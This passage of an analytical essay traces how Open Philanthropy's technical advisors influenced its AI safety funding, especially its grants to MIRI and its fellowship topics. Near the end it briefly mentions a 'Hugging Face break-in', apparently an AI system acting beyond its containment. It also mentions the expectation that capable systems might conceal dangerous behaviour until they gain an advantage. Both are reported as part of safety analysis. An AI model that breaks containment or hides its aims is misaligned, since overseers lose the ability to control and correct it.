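In July 2017 Dewey published a long essay about what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the central part of Agent Foundations. It covered topics such as how a reasoner should learn about a world it is part of, and how it should choose when others can predict its decisions.

Dewey reconstructed MIRI's case as follows. Advanced AI will have an enormous impact, and after some point people may be unable to correct it. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so designers should work out such an account first. Soares replied that this was a decent summary, but that he did not expect most flaws to be catastrophic. He thought it more likely that a careful team would see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

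Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be disastrous. His doubts were about whether MIRI's kind of theory would help, and he put rough numbers on them:

- He gave about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced systems. He had found no case in which a complete theory of this sort had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system.
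- Few AI researchers supported the work. With this added, he put the chance that a mature version would significantly help at about 20%, assuming that little other safety research took place.
- Other safety research would take place, and he thought some of it looked better. That brought him down to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to funding.

The advisors clearly affected the second step. Dewey called their assessment "probably the single biggest data point" on how AI researchers viewed the work. He had spent much more time with them than with the external reviewers and trusted that their opinions came from technical knowledge and research taste rather than from dislike of MIRI's manner.

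Christiano's influence on the third step was at least as strong. The alternative Dewey favoured, training systems to reason as people do or in ways that people approve of, was largely the research programme of Christiano, himself an advisor. Dewey wrote that his views on this were heavily based on Christiano's writing, though he was describing a broader family of approaches and did not claim to speak for Christiano.

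Christiano explained the central idea in the discussion below the essay. A person can spend an hour on a task and train a system to do it in milliseconds. That system can then spend an hour on something harder and train its own successor. If every step works, each system is more capable than the last and still reasons in ways that people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster. Readers objected that small errors might accumulate over generations, and that a system restricted in this way might lose out to systems built with less care. Christiano had put the odds that his approach could work at roughly even.

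One reader thought Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's mainly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI as well. Dewey still found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid, "despite it only being Paul making those arguments", acknowledging how much rested on one advisor.

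Scientists can be expected to show some bias when they assess a competing programme, but Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisors about MIRI, so if rivalry affected his advice, it did not make him MIRI's harshest critic. Dewey did not simply repeat the advisors' views either. The advisors, his colleagues and MIRI all sent him comments on a draft, many of which were critical and some of which conflicted. He published it while saying that parts of it were very likely wrong.

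It is hard to say how a higher estimate would have affected MIRI's funding. Without the third step, Dewey's own figure would have been 20% instead of 10%. At 10% he was already excited to support some of this research, thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. At 20% he could plausibly have favoured growth.

Dewey also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. Since few AI researchers liked MIRI's theory, grants for it would recruit fewer of them. The field's lack of interest therefore counted against MIRI both as evidence that the work was unpromising and as a limit on how many people it could attract. Replacing the four advisors would have changed only part of this assessment, because most machine learning researchers would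 still have been uninterested.

Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed their lack of interest on social dynamics and poor communication. A very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work had convinced him. He did not excuse the lack of interest in MIRI's other theoretical work in the same way, partly because he knew of no comparable endorsement from AI researchers. Three months later, Open Philanthropy cited such an endorsement when it renewed MIRI's grant.

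### What MIRI received anyway

The advisors were still sceptical on balance when Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's funding in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years. It added about $2.7 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" as the investigator. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

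The 2019 grant was in addition to the 2017 one. If MIRI was paid both in equal yearly instalments, it received about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped, well above the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. The three grants after the sceptical review total $14.1 million, so the advisors' influence did not amount to a veto.

Open Philanthropy's staff had a reason to fund MIRI that did not depend on persuading the advisors. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was probably useful for some people in the field to focus on how standard approaches could go wrong, and that MIRI might be especially well suited to this. By that reasoning, an advisor's remark that MIRI's methods were unusual could count in MIRI's favour.

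By a rough estimate, the original refusal cost MIRI $1.25 million over two years. Two years at $1.5 million would have been $3 million, but MIRI received $500,000 for the first year and, after the renewal, about $1.25 million for the next. This suggests that the refusal mostly delayed the money by a year or so. That could still matter to a group hoping to hire four to six researchers, but it did not come close to excluding an agenda from the field.

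These sums overstate the funding for Agent Foundations, since all the grants were for general support and MIRI could also spend them on machine learning, workshops or internships. The separate committee in 2019 also complicates the argument, because the advisors' preferences may have continued to guide technical grants to professors and students even while MIRI received its money through a different process.

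A more sympathetic panel would also have been hard to assemble. A critic who thought Open Philanthropy had relied too heavily on machine learning researchers suggested eight contributors to an online forum about Agent Foundations. Two of them, Abram Demski and Vadim Kosoy, had written or co-written papers in the sample under review. Demski and two others had joined MIRI by the time the critic wrote. These people would probably have judged the research more favourably, but their conflicts of interest would have been worse than Christiano's.

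### Topics for doctoral students

The advisors helped define research areas more directly through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which pays for doctoral study in machine learning. In its guidance for applicants, Open Philanthropy said it looked for useful topics by imagining that developers would build very powerful AI with today's most common general methods, asking how such systems might fail to do what their designers intended, and then considering what research would help.

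For examples, it asked its technical advisors, whom it described as researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and other AI researchers interested in the problem. Those affiliations fit the four advisors of 2016 after Amodei and Christiano moved to OpenAI. Many of the suggestions concerned reward learning, reliability or interpretability. Reward learning means teaching a system goals too complicated to write down. Reliability means getting it to behave well in situations that differ from its training, including ones an attacker has designed. Interpretability means finding out how a trained system reaches its decisions.

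These are sensible topics, and all three have become large areas of research. But the method for finding them favored machine learning from the start, because it involved imagining a future system built like today's. Someone who does this will naturally look for ways to improve today's systems, while a researcher studying logical uncertainty would first have to dispute that future systems will be built this way.

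Open Philanthropy tried to soften the signal by encouraging applications on other topics, saying that it expected fellows to develop their own, and naming MIRI among the groups working on the problem. It also acknowledged that its reading lists gave too much space to recent papers, deep learning, and authors its staff had talked to. Applicants might reasonably have paid more attention to the lists than to the caveats.

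Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) describes the ten students it chose that year from more than 380 applicants, at an expected cost of $2.3 million over five years. Dan Hendrycks worked on how models perform in unforeseen situations, and Leqi Liu on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Ethan Perez wanted systems to answer questions that people cannot, which is close to the oversight problem in the 2016 paper. Other students' work was further from the suggested topics, such as Cody Coleman's on making machine learning cheaper. None of the ten descriptions mentions anything like Agent Foundations.

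That absence is weak evidence of a preference. If 20 of 380 applicants had proposed such work and Open Philanthropy had chosen ten people by lottery, it would have picked none of the 20 about 58% of the time. The number who actually proposed such work is unknown, and a fellowship for machine learning students was unlikely to attract many of them.

Steinhardt co-supervised two of the ten, Hendrycks and Frances Ding, at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy may have shared his taste in research, or known his students better than most. Students who cared about safety also had good reason to seek him out.

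By 2025 the signals were much stronger, and Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) openly steered applicants away from some topics.

### Sorting the grants by topic

The table sorts only eight well-documented grants from 2016 to 2019. These include funding that helped Stuart Russell start a centre at Berkeley, where researchers worked on teaching AI systems what people value. A full count would require a description of every technical grant and a rule for classifying general support.

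| Main subject | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations and MIRI's other work | MIRI, 2016, 2017 and 2019 | $6.9 million |
| Machine learning at universities | Liang, 2017; Steinhardt, 2019; AI Fellowship, 2019 class | $4.8 million |
| Learning human values | Russell's centre at Berkeley, 2016 | About $5.5 million |
| Partnership with a leading lab | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million |

MIRI received about 40% of this money excluding OpenAI, and about 15% including it. Both figures overstate its share of the whole programme, because most of the grants missing from this total went to other groups. Still, MIRI received more than Liang, Steinhardt and the 2019 fellows combined, which would be surprising if the advisors' research preferences had decided everything.

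Even a complete table of grants would not show whether the advisors' preferences shaped what was funded. A small share for mathematical theory could mean that Open Philanthropy turned such work down, or that hardly anyone outside MIRI proposed it. Open Philanthropy's staff saw MIRI as unusually ready to spend money on safety research, while most technical safety work also needed a lot of staff time to set up. To separate these explanations, the table would have to include rejected proposals and the reasons for each rejection.

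### Why cause is hard to show

Grants that match the advisors' research preferences don't by themselves show that the advisors influenced what was funded. If Open Philanthropy picked advisors who already agreed with it, its grants would match their preferences even if it had ignored their advice.

There is some reason to suspect that the advisors' research preferences shaped what was funded. But Karnofsky had developed his own objection to MIRI's arguments by about 2011, long before he had a panel of AI advisors, though he later lost confidence in it. He was also not inclined to treat machine learning researchers as the final authority. In 2016, he wrote on a page published by Open Philanthropy that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also had a hunch that safety research belonged close to cutting-edge work on capabilities.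 It attributed this hunch to its staff and advisors together, so it is unclear who had persuaded whom.

The idea that the advisors were chosen for their views on AI safety fits some of them poorly. Karnofsky had come to trust Amodei through their work on biology, so he is unlikely to have first sought him out for his views on AI safety. Christiano had begun with an approach closer to MIRI's and moved towards machine learning over time. Christiano, Amodei and Karnofsky also shared a house, so any of them could have influenced the others' opinions.

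Dewey's essay is better evidence of influence than the pattern of grants, because he said where his beliefs came from. It supports a fairly strong conclusion about his thinking but a weaker one about what was funded, because he was ambivalent about helping MIRI expand in July 2017 and Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for MIRI that October.

A change of staff might help separate the two influences. Cotra wrote in 2023 that the technical programme had changed leadership and direction several times since 2015, and that she was starting almost from scratch. This suggests the staff's own views mattered a good deal, but AI was also changing quickly, and any new team would have found different projects worth funding.

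A funder could learn more with little effort by asking each investigator to write down a provisional decision before hearing from the advisors and another afterwards. Across fifty grants, comparing the two would show how often advice altered a decision and whether it favoured particular subjects. The comparison would miss potential applicants who never approached the funder, and it would not remove the effect of earlier conversations, but it would still be better evidence than anything Open Philanthropy has published on the question.

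### What studies of expert reviewers have found

Researchers have studied similar preferences in medical science, where there are enough grant applications to measure them. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined nearly 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant's work if the reviewer had recently cited it. Permanent members of a review committee have more influence than temporary ones, so she could compare applicants whose work was equally familiar to the committee but who had been cited by different numbers of permanent members.

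Applications of the same quality did better when more of the permanent members worked in their area. These reviewers were also better at telling strong applications in that area from weak ones. Li estimated the quality of both successful and unsuccessful applications, partly from citations to related papers. On balance, the reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their favouritism harmed them.

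In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower, not higher, scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Reviewers also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The study used a grant competition at a medical research university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, for 2,130 scores in total.

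The two results may be compatible. Li's reviewers sat on committees that repeatedly divided money among fields, so an expert who supported an application also helped her own field. In the university experiment, reviewers scored proposals individually and had less to gain for their field. Experts close to a proposal's topic may notice more faults when they are only scoring, but still argue for their field when they help divide the budget.

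Both patterns appear in the MIRI review. Christiano, the advisor who knew MIRI's problems best, was the most optimistic about its work, and a specialist gave the theorem-proving paper its warmest technical review. But reviewers who knew online learning were hard on the paper about delayed answers. The penalty for novelty also seems relevant, since Soares said that MIRI deliberately looked for questions outside the established parts of computer science. With so few reviews, though, one could find an example to support almost any theory of reviewer bias.

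Li's study is most relevant to the advisors' role in setting priorities. Four machine learning researchers would probably be good at telling strong machine learning proposals from weak ones, but somewhat too keen to fund machine learning in general. A funder could keep much of the benefit of their expertise by dividing its budget between subjects before asking specialists to choose within each one.

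### The disagreement underneath

The advisors and MIRI agreed on more than their verdicts suggest. Soares accepted that, by default, people would not have a strong, principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He attributed most of the difference in research priorities to disagreement about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. He had in mind a change as large as the move from expert systems, which follow rules that people write, to deep learning.

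The value of MIRI's research depends on two assumptions, that safety requires deep understanding and that research can redirect the field away from deep learning. If the first is false, the theory is much less urgent, and if the second is false, it may apply only to machines that nobody builds. To use invented numbers, someone who gives the first a 90% chance and the second a 50% chance will put the chance of both at 45%, while someone who says 40% and 10% will put it at 4%. Neither pair of numbers is absurd, yet the second person would see less than a tenth as much promise in the same theorems, and reviewing the proofs more carefully would hardly narrow the gap.

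Redirecting the field away from deep learning looks harder in late 2026 than it did in 2016. Leading labs still use deep learning to build their most capable systems, and they have far more money, equipment and skill invested in it. But MIRI had only seven technical research staff in 2016, so their failure to redirect a whole industry is modest evidence about what a larger or earlier effort could have achieved.

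The evidence on whether AI can be made safe without deep understanding is more mixed. Learning from human judgements, which Amodei and Christiano helped to develop, became a standard part of training chatbots. Dewey had said he would be very surprised if approaches of this kind could not be applied to early advanced systems, and so far they have been applied successfully. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that safety research, once mostly theorising and persuasion, now offers many well-defined projects. He works at Anthropic and has an interest in thinking so, but many people at other organisations would agree. The abundance of projects shows that researchers can make progress, but it is weaker evidence that the progress will be enough.

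OpenAI needed outside help to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, which lends some support to Soares's concern about systems whose reasoning people do not understand. Better containment, however, might have prevented the break-in without any new theory of reasoning. Dewey had expected early systems to fail in ways that would alert researchers to gaps in their understanding, and the break-in was arguably such a failure. He also expected some dangerous behaviour to appear only in systems capable enough to conceal it until they had the advantage, a possibility that experience with weaker systems cannot rule out.

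The advisors had agreed most strongly that Agent Foundations was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. Halfway through that period, this scenario looks considerably more likely than it did to most people in 2016. By the advisors' reasoning, that makes the decision not to fund MIRI's growth look better. Soares could just as well take it to mean that labs are approaching the situation he feared, with very capable systems and no principled account of how they reason.
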